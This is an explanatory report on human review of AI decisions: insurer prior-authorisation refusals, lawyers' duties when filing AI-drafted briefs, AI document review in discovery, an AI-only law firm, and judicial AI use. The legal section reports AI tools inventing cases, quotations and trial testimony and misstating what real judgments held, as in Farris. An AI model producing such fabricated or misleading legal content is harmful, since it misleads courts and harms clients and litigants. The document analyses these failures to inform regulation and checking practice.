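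For every 1,000 refusals reviewed, the doctor corrects 30, preventing $300,000 of harm, but wrongly approves 95 treatments, wasting $95,000. For every 1,000 approvals reviewed, the same doctor stops 30 unnecessary treatments, saving $30,000, but wrongly refuses 95 patients, causing $950,000 of harm. Although the doctor is equally accurate at both, reviewing refusals produces a net benefit of $205,000 and reviewing approvals a net loss of $920,000.

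This reason for requiring review depends on the software's capability. In the example, once fewer than about 1.6 per cent of its refusals are wrong, having the doctor review them does more harm than good. The balance also depends on the treatment. An unnecessary spinal implant can injure a patient as well as waste money, so a wrong approval may sometimes be worse than a wrong refusal. However, a doctor has already requested any treatment the software approves. If the software could refuse alone, it would overrule that doctor without any other clinician having looked at the case.

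Another justification is that insurers save money by refusing treatment, so they have less reason to look for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals, which they pay for. In Washington, an insurer generally cannot withdraw an approval on medical grounds, so it usually has to pay for treatment that its software wrongly approved.

Neither better software nor a doctor on the insurer's payroll solves this problem. The insurer can choose how the software treats doubtful cases, so a system could be right 99 per cent of the time and still make nearly all its errors in the insurer's favour. If profit is the concern, the reviewer should be independent of the insurer, or regulators should audit a random sample of refusals. Washington already lets patients take a refusal to an independent review organisation, usually after they have used the insurer's own complaints process.

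WISeR worsens the conflict of interest because its contractors earn a share of the savings from the requests they refuse. CMS responds in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that clinicians review every refusal, and that it audits the contractors and cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions. A contractor also gets only one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and loses it if the doctor or patient gets the refusal overturned.

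The audits are the most convincing part of this reply, because without them the contractor risks losing a payment only if somebody contests the refusal. A doctor who doesn't resubmit can appeal only after providing the treatment and having Medicare deny the claim. If the patient gives up instead, the contractor keeps its payment unless an audit finds the error.

The last possible justification is legitimacy, the idea that a person denied care is owed a human who can hear reasons. The sponsors of the state laws have not relied on this alone. Becker argued that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs", a claim about capability that may become false. Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's bill, came closer to the legitimacy argument when she said that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats,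 *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026).

Patients have a claim to be heard however accurate the software is, but these laws do little to satisfy it, because the reviewing doctor normally reads a file and never speaks to the patient. California requires insurers to give the treating doctor, but not the patient, a direct telephone number for the professional responsible for the decision. WISeR's discussions are also between clinicians.

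A law based on a right to be heard could let software refuse treatment first, as long as the patient could quickly reach a person with the power to reverse the decision. A Maryland bill on human review of complaints about refusals made by AI would have come closer to such a law, but its sponsor withdrew it in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). The existing rules therefore fit the concerns about harm and profit better than they fit this right.

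### How a law can prevent signing without review

The state laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer and the insurer.

| State | Who must be involved in a refusal | What that person must consider | What the insurer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed clinician competent in the issues | The treating doctor's recommendation, and the patient's history and circumstances | The clinician's name and direct number, to the treating doctor |
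| Washington | A licensed clinician working within their scope of practice | The same as in California | The clinician's credentials and specialties, to the patient and doctor |
| Georgia | A clinical peer | No list in the new law | Nothing specific to AI |
| Maryland | A physician in the same specialty, alone or on a panel | No list for the reviewer in the AI law | Use of AI in refusals, to the regulator |

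None of the four sets a minimum time for a review, though some set a maximum. In California an insurer normally has five business days to decide, and in Washington it has three calendar days for an electronic request. These limits protect patients from delay but also put pressure on the reviewer. Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) warns that under weak laws on human review, even a cursory look can become an "escape clause" for a business.

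A doctor could not consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so refusals at Cigna's speed would break the California and Washington rules. But to prove a violation, a regulator needs to know what the doctor opened and for how long. A law could require insurers to record this and to give reviewers the full file instead of the software's summary. It could also ban targets that reward reviewers for agreeing with the software, as an early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have done.

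Insurers should also report how often their doctors reject the software's recommendations to refuse treatment. Washington will require them to report the share of refusals that AI aided, but that figure doesn't show whether the doctors ever disagreed. If a doctor accepts all of 10,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the doctor may not be reading the files. An independent audit of a random sample would show which, and would catch errors due to automation bias that a time limit would miss.

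If doctors had spent five minutes properly reviewing each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review would cost $12.50, and an insurer would probably pay many of the smallest claims rather than review them.

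## What must a lawyer check before filing AI-assisted work in court?

American and English courts generally let lawyers draft with AI, but whoever signs the document is responsible for what it contains. The lawyer who signs also knows that an opponent will read the filing looking for mistakes, whereas the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in 1.2 seconds could expect that few people would look at their work again.

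### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign every written submission. By filing it, that person certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

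An invented case breaches the last of these. "A fake opinion is not existing law," a New York judge wrote in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to attract wide attention. A federal appeals court quoted the line in March 2026, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Rule 11 covers only what the signer knows and believes after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a lawyer who reads a case carefully but misunderstands it has probably complied, while one who never opened it probably has not.

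In England, the High Court said in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they would answer for a trainee's work.

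An error in the Ayinde filing shows why the lawyer has to read the source. The barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision. The section exists, but it says the council "may" do so.

English courts can refer a careless lawyer to a regulator or order the lawyer to pay the other side's wasted costs. They can also imprison someone for contempt, but only if that person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

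### How the rules have tightened

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applied lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. It told managers to set clear policies but, as the legal-data company Vaquill (2026) notes, said how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Each lawyer therefore had to decide how much checking was enough.

Courts have since written more definite rules. New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and litigants who use AI to understand its limits and to make sure their filings cite no fictitious authority (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). Florida's rule goes further. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and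 Judicial Administration 2.515*). If that is untrue, the court may impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Florida's older requirement that a document have "good grounds" to support it covers only what the signer knows and believes. The new requirement has no such limit, so as worded, a signer who checked carefully but missed an error has still made a false representation, although the judge may choose not to punish it.

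The Florida court also stopped local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, as the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* had done. This seems sensible, because a false citation does the same damage whoever wrote it, and a judge can't tell from a disclosure whether the citations are right. Certification has a weakness too, according to Macintosh Zheng (2026) in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, because people who don't know that AI invents cases will certify in good faith that theirs are real. He is developing a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it applies equally to Florida's rule.

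The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI and declined to adopt it, Vaquill reports. Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that a working group of the Civil Justice Council in England is considering changes to the rules on court documents.

### How the check failed in Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a failed check in unusual detail. John Farris had pleaded guilty to the charges, and the trial court increased his sentencing level for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase.

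A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the tool produced a first draft. Howe worked in the same file for six hours, adding to the draft, and then filed it. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, which the brief also relied on, the court had removed an increase because of a counting rule unrelated to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had supervised anyone, although that defendant had admitted doing so.

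All the authorities were real, so looking up each citation would have revealed nothing wrong. The check failed because Howe worked on the draft without comparing it with its sources. Six hours was more than enough time to read two judgments. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program, and the court replied that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong. It also criticised him for relying on "staff", instead of himself or another lawyer, to supervise the AI's work.

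The court denied Howe his fee for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent its opinion to the officials responsible for lawyer discipline. Farris, who could not reasonably have been expected to find the errors, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### The four parts of a citation check

A full check of a citation has to establish four things:

1. The case exists, and its name matches the volume and page given.
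2. Any quotation from it is accurate.
3. The case supports the proposition for which the lawyer cites it.
4. The case is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has deprived it of authority.

Good software can now do most of the work for the first two checks if it has the full text of the cases. It can help with the third and fourth, but a lawyer still has to read the cases.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave AI agents access to legal search tools. All but the weakest model found more than 80 per cent of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. False alarms were a bigger problem, because the free database the agents used, CourtListener, is incomplete. Of 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds and GPT-5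 a quarter. A lawyer who subscribes to a fuller database should get fewer false alarms.

GPT-5 also found 95 per cent of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two, though weaker models found only about half. A simple program could also find these changes by comparing the quotation with the judgment, provided it has the text. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

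It is harder to check whether a case supports a proposition, because a judgment can discuss the right subject without supporting the lawyer's point. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models a passage of legal writing and the material it cited. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93 to 100 per cent of the time. When he kept the right case but changed the page number, they detected it 37 to 61 per cent of the time in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

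Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best results on briefs, caught 83 per cent of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the valid citations. In a brief with 40 page citations, four of them wrong, it would flag about three of the wrong ones and four of the valid ones. A lawyer who read only the flagged pages would save a lot of time but would probably leave one error in the brief.

These figures may be slightly too pessimistic. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84 to 88 per cent of the time, so some of the "missed" errors may have been acceptable citations. Stronger models have also come out since both tests, though better models alone will not supply missing page numbers or judgments.

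Lawyers have long checked whether a case is still good law by using commercial services called citators, whose editors flag cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. Citators make mistakes, but AI is not yet a proven replacement. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave older models passages in which a later court discussed an earlier case. The best model classified 79 per cent of the 239 examples correctly but missed nine of the 30 in which the earlier case had lost its authority. The test was also easier than real work, where the lawyer must first find the later decision.

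None of the four parts covers facts. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court dealt with a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A citation checker compares a filing with published cases, so it would not have detected the invented testimony. The lawyer needed to check the filing against the trial record.

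### How often research tools are wrong

The best-known error rates for AI legal research tools are now old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent. The tools gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out, the paper was last updated in May 2024, before the release of the products that have since replaced or joined those it tested.

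Newer tests don't settle how good the current products are. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools. The lawyers were right 71 per cent of the time and the AI products 79 to 81 per cent, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). However, the test did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. It is still useful for a lawyer to check the AI's answers, because reading a cited case is easier than finding the answer from scratch.

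*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research, which look up legal texts before answering. The best one made at least one unsupported or false claim in 8 per cent of its answers about a national civil code and 20 per cent of those about the GDPR. A different system did worst on each text, making such claims in nearly half of its answers.

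General chatbots also still invent cases. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong name fell from about 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one such error at the 1.2 per cent rate, and a 74 per cent chance at the 6.6 per cent rate.

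### What the counts of fake citations show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used count of real incidents. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Of those 2,184 decisions, 1,492 were American.

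Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

In Canada, Macintosh Zheng found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Self-represented litigants had submitted them in 87 of those decisions. By June the list had grown to 177 decisions, including some about other misuse of AI. Macintosh Zheng's *Beyond Fake Cases*, published in Slaw, describes a litigant who quoted paragraph 150 of a decision with only 124 paragraphs.

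Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 361 entries would represent about one in 280 filings if American lawyers filed 100,000 such documents in the first nine months of 2026, and about one in 28,000 if they filed ten million. For the same reason, the larger number of entries for people without lawyers doesn't show that they make more mistakes per filing.

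The counts also leave out errors that nobody noticed and some that judges noticed. In 54 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the judge or tribunal mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so the true total was probably higher than 211.

### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Liu and colleagues cite the growing number of cases as evidence that sanctions have not solved the problem, and some judges have said that lighter penalties failed to deter lawyers. The total has grown, but sanctions may still have made individual lawyers more careful. If use of AI grew faster than the number of detected errors, the error rate fell. Growth has also slowed. American entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold in 2025 and are on pace to slightly more than double in 2026. The slowdown could be due to deterrence, or to courts no longer writing about every incident.

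A court could measure how often filings cite invented cases by checking a random sample each year. The sample should include filings from before 2022 for comparison, since people made citation errors before they had chatbots. Liu and colleagues used old briefs as correct examples, but their agent found more than ten mistakes in them.

Fines alone may not deter much. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee would need eight hours, worth $2,400, to check a brief properly. If courts caught one bad brief in ten and imposed a $3,000 penalty, the median in Vaquill's count, the expected penalty for skipping the check would be $300. Harm to the lawyer's reputation could cost much more, but only if the court finds the error and names the lawyer.

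Penalties are also unpredictable. *Inconsistent consequences* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports that Canadian courts imposed a serious sanction in 38 per cent of their decisions on AI misuse, and tribunals in 7 per cent. One lawyer had to pay $17,550, while another order was for $100. In the United States, some courts have become much stricter. The Sixth Circuit imposed more than $100,000 on two lawyers shortly before *Farris*, according to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI.

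Heavier penalties will do less to stop people who represent themselves from citing fake cases. Many don't know that cases supplied by AI might be fake, and few can pay for the databases they would need to check them.

### If AI never invented a case

If an AI tool never invented cases, lawyers would have no reason to check that each case exists. Rule 11 would probably let them stop, since it requires only a reasonable inquiry. But such a tool would not have made Howe's briefs any less misleading, because all the cases he cited were real.

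The tool's limitations would stop being a reason for the whole check only if it also quoted accurately, described cases correctly and identified those that were no longer good law. It would have to be very reliable, because briefs contain many citations. If 1 per cent of citations had errors, about a third of briefs with 40 citations would contain at least one. For only one such brief in 100 to contain an error, the tool could make only about one error in 4,000 citations. An audit would have to sample about 12,000 citations and find no errors to show that level of accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

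Even then, the liability reason for sign-off would remain, because the court needs to know who will answer for a false statement. Florida's rule would work well with such a tool because it makes the signer responsible for the citations without specifying how to check them, so a lawyer could rely on the tool entirely and bear the risk. Under *Ayinde*, lawyers would still have to check the results against an authoritative source, unless the courts came to accept the tool as one.

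Holding a signer responsible for a brief is fair only if the signer had a real chance to check it. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities but fined two of them $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. If courts want signatures to prevent errors, they could also require the lawyers who draft a brief to send it to the signer early enough to read.

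## Which legal work no longer needs a lawyer to read every item?

Since 2012, American courts have let lawyers leave most of the reading in discovery to software and check samples of its work. In discovery, each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. A lawyer can check every citation in a brief within a day or two, but a company's lawyers may have to search a million documents before a trial. At one minute each, those documents would take one person nearly 17,000 hours to read.

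### Recall and precision

Lawyers judge a document search by two figures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. Precision is the share of documents marked as relevant that are relevant. If a company holds 10,000 relevant documents and its lawyers mark 16,000, of which 8,000 are relevant, recall is 80 per cent and precision is 50 per cent. The other side misses evidence when recall is low, and people have to read irrelevant documents when precision is low. Neither figure means much alone, because a company could achieve perfect recall by handing over every document it has.

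Software-assisted review can be more complete and accurate than reading every document, although many lawyers assumed the opposite. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared the two using data from an exercise sponsored by a US government institute. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock requests. On five requests, teams using software averaged 76.7 per cent recall and 84.7 per cent precision. Law students and professional reviewers read samples from the same collection, and their results imply that reading all of it would have given 59.3 per cent recall and 31.7 per cent precision.

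The study shows that the software-assisted searches were more precise. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that they missed more relevant documents. It covers only two of the teams that took part, and Cormack's own team ran four of the five searches. A person read every document that his team produced. The software was used mainly to rule out the documents that nobody would read, about 98 per cent of the collection.

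Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65 per cent to be plain errors and 4 per cent to be debatable. One reviewer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., although the request was for documents about destroying evidence.

### How courts came to accept machine classification

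Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first judge to approve this kind of review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). With the software of the time, lawyers labelled some documents and a model used the labels to rank the rest. According to Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, Peck cited the Enron study and wrote that a review method should aim for higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

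His approval depended on quality control. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues quote him in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* as saying that lawyers must design "an appropriate process", including suitable testing. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck held that this testing, too, should be proportionate to the case, and the court set a procedure for checking whether each side had produced enough. By then such software was becoming routine in large cases.

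Generative AI reopened the question because it needs no labelled examples. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and the model classifies each document, with a reason and supporting quotations. In late 2025 the parties in *EEOC v. Tesla* proposed to allow this use of generative AI by agreement, according to TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). But the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) noted that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI for these decisions.

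The first federal decision to accept generative AI for document review came in July 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, by Peck (2026), now a lawyer at DLA Piper, explains that LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow the collection, then let an AI tool decide which documents were relevant. People checked samples from each category. The court treated the tool like older document review software.

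The ruling is weaker support than it may seem, because the plaintiffs never objected to the AI making the final decisions and because it binds no other court. An English tribunal was more cautious in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tribunal in *Gormsen v. Meta* found AI review generally acceptable where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle a case that complex.

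### Sampling the discarded documents

If lawyers don't read every document the software discards, they have to estimate how many relevant ones are among them. They do this with a sampled audit, in which they read a random selection of the discarded documents and calculate the elusion rate, the share that are relevant.

Suppose software sorts one million documents and marks 50,000 as relevant. If 90 per cent of those truly are, the search has found 45,000 relevant documents. Lawyers then read 2,000 of the 950,000 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5 per cent. At that rate the software has missed about 4,750 documents, so

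recall = 45,000 / (45,000 + 4,750) ≈ 90 per cent.

This estimate is based on only 10 documents, and another random sample could easily have contained 6 or 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.92 per cent. The software may therefore have missed between about 2,300 and 8,700 documents, which puts recall between about 84 and 95 per cent. The recall range would be slightly wider if the 90 per cent precision also came from a sample.

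The people who read the sample can be wrong too. If they recognise only 60 per cent of relevant documents, about the average in the Enron study, the sample really contained about 17 relevant documents and recall is nearer 85 per cent. Mistaking irrelevant documents for relevant ones makes recall look lower than it is. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that these readers should not know at first how the software classified each document. That guards against automation bias, but it requires mixing in some documents that the software marked as relevant.

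When relevant documents are rare, a low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 of them. The elusion rate is only 0.67 per cent, but the discard pile is so large that this amounts to about a third of all the relevant documents. Recall is therefore about 67 per cent, with a confidence interval from 41 to 83 per cent.

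Recall also weights every document equally, although a single email can decide a case. A sample of 2,000 from 950,000 documents has about a 1 in 475 chance of including any particular one. Lawyers should therefore read the missed documents as well as count them. If the ten in the example are duplicate meeting invitations, the search was probably good enough, but if one is a director's instruction to hide a defect, the lawyers should search again.

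### Who may see the error rates

A defendant benefits if its search misses a damaging email, so the other side has good reason to want the sampling results. In *Schulte*, the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the AI's work. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's documents. But ComplexDiscovery points out that only LinkedIn has the data to measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore had to identify a deficiency before they could see the figures most likely to reveal it.

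Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing on disclosure in advance. A week after *Schulte*, a judge in the same federal district approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Each side must disclose its instructions to the AI and report any change to them within three business days. It must also sample the discarded documents with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The parties expect no more than 3 per cent of the discarded documents to be relevant, a measure called the elusion rate.

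That limit can still allow many missed documents. In the million-document example, an elusion rate of 3 per cent would mean 28,500 missed documents and a recall of only 61 per cent. A limit on elusion protects the other side only if the parties also consider how many relevant documents the search found.

A lawyer must still sign the response to a discovery request, certifying that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer no longer has to read each document, and the signature instead covers the instructions, the sampling and the decision to stop searching. This works because the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, not a perfect one. A missed email doesn't by itself make the certification false. Florida's rule on citations is stricter, since a single invented case breaches it.

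Lawyers also have to withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, and *Schulte* does not remove the separate review for these. If that review misses a document, the opponent may read it before anyone notices. The *Cerebras* order reduces the damage by providing that handing over a privileged document does not waive the privilege.

### Garfield, an AI law firm

In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield acts only for claimants, using the small claims court to pursue customers who owe a business £10,000 or less. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* says other law firms can offer the service under their own names. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that Garfield charges £2 a letter and can also draft claim forms,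 settlement letters and replies to documents from the other side.

Under the authorisation, the system may take a step only if the client approves it, and it may not propose case law, where language models were especially likely to invent material. The ban on case law removes the error that has caused lawyers most trouble in court. Client approval is a useful check on facts but a poor one on law, because a builder knows whether a customer has paid an invoice but may not know whether the contract allows interest.

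Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. But at £2 a letter, solicitors have little time to read each one. If a solicitor costs £120 an hour, one minute of reading costs the full £2. The business therefore depends on solicitors eventually checking only a sample of letters, as doctors do in the last stage of Utah's prescription pilots.

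Akber Datoo compares a lawyer in this position to a fuse, which absorbs a failure but does not direct the current. The comparison fits a solicitor who merely takes responsibility for thousands of unread letters, but it fits less well if the solicitor also sets the system's rules, reads enough letters to estimate its error rate and can stop the system.

### The Mazur litigation

English law reserves only a few legal activities for authorised people. One is conducting litigation, which includes starting a court case. Doing this without authorisation is a crime. Giving legal advice is not reserved, so a company can offer an advice chatbot in England without employing a solicitor.

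In 2025 the High Court ruled on *Mazur*, a dispute over legal fees in which an unqualified employee had handled much of the case. The judge held that such employees may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling cast doubt on the way many law firms worked. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, then asked the SRA whether AI could legitimately make key decisions in a case, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*.

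The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026. The Law Society had first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents in every case before an unqualified person starts it, even if a deadline is about to pass and the solicitor can't be reached. The SRA accepted an exception for simple debt claims under rigorous controls, and the Law Society then adopted the same exception.

In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that the legislation does not require a lawyer to approve every litigation task in advance. An unqualified person may carry out any such task on behalf of an authorised individual who keeps responsibility for it. Some work will need approval first, but for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to hold regular meetings and "sample" the unqualified person's work. The court left the details to regulators.

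The judgment concerns people, so it doesn't settle what AI may do. But its reasoning supports the position of firms like Garfield, because a solicitor who directs the software and takes responsibility for it seems to be the one conducting the litigation. Lady Justice Andrews warned that an unqualified person commits an offence if they aren't really acting on the solicitor's behalf. By analogy, a firm could not make its AI service lawful just by putting a solicitor's name on the website.

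People without lawyers gain less from the ruling. They may conduct their own cases but may not delegate that right to an unauthorised person. A tenant can ask a chatbot to draft a claim and then file it herself, but a company with no solicitor would probably break the law if it took responsibility for filing it for her.

### Do the restrictions protect clients or lawyers?

American states generally restrict more than England does, because their bans on unauthorised practice usually cover legal advice tailored to a person's case. Clients often can't tell good advice from bad until they have lost, and an unlicensed adviser may have no insurance. The US Federal Trade Commission acted on a similar concern against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer, and in 2025 it finalised an order requiring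 the company to pay $193,000.

That case concerned misleading advertising, which governments can punish even if they let non-lawyers give legal advice. The law firm MillerKing had earlier sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit because the firm had not shown that it had lost any business because of DoNotPay.

The strongest evidence against broad restrictions is that many people have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds American legal aid, estimated in 2022 that people on low incomes got no legal help, or too little, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. For most of these problems, the realistic alternative to an AI adviser is no adviser. But some AI advice is worse than none, as litigants who cited cases that AI had invented have found.

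Utah is one of the states that have tried to widen access to legal services. In 2020 its Supreme Court began a programme that let approved companies test new kinds of service, including some provided by non-lawyers or software. In New York, which bans non-lawyers from giving legal advice, the non-profit Upsolve wanted to train them to advise people facing debt lawsuits. A federal judge allowed this in 2022 on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court overturned the order in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a less demanding test to the ban.

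England's rules are also hard to explain by risk alone. Anyone may advise a tenant on whether to sue, which takes judgment, but only an authorised person may take responsibility for issuing the claim form on her behalf. Stephen Nelson quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who called the activities reserved for authorised people "historical anachronisms" that often emerged from political bargaining. There is still a reason to regulate who issues claims, because a claim forces somebody else to respond and takes up court time.

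Cheap litigation can also harm defendants. Garfield acts only for claimants, so a business can spend a few pounds to pursue a debt while the person it pursues may have no comparable help. If the aim is to help people who would otherwise have no lawyer, regulators should encourage tools for defendants too.

The *Mazur* appeal shows how a restriction can hurt the people it is meant to protect. At law centres, which help people who cannot afford a solicitor, a few authorised lawyers supervise unqualified staff. The High Court's decision threatened this arrangement, which the Court of Appeal then found lawful. Clients still have a solicitor who is responsible for the work, without having to pay for one to do all of it.

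A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a company that has no solicitor but carries insurance, accepts responsibility for its advice and submits to independent audits. If the audits showed that its clients did at least as well as those of ordinary law firms, banning it would mainly protect lawyers' income.

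## Must a judge be human?

A business that hires Garfield chooses to rely on AI and can go elsewhere. If the court used AI to decide the claim, the customer on the other side would have to obey the result without having that choice. Courts have allowed the use of AI in much of a judge's work, but the rules in England, the United States and the EU all reserve the decision for a person.

Judges decide cases, but they and their staff also research the law, summarise the papers, draft orders and work out what happened. In criminal cases, some judges also consult a score that predicts whether the defendant will offend again.

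### What the rules allow for each task

Summarising is the least disputed use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists it as potentially useful for English judges, who must check the summary and still read the original documents. Doing so takes up much of the time the summary saves, though the summary can help them decide what to read first. American appeal courts use AI for simpler tasks. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49 per cent of last year's appeals, uses it to turn handwritten papers into readable text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

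The English guidance advises against using AI for legal research that a judge can't verify. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That objection depends on what AI can currently do, and it is quickly becoming outdated. Scottish Legal News reports that by June 2026 the Ministry of Justice was planning to trial AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases.

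A judge in England may use AI to help prepare a judgment, usually without having to disclose it, but is personally responsible for the result. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, commits the courts to AI that supports judges' decisions without replacing them. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled.

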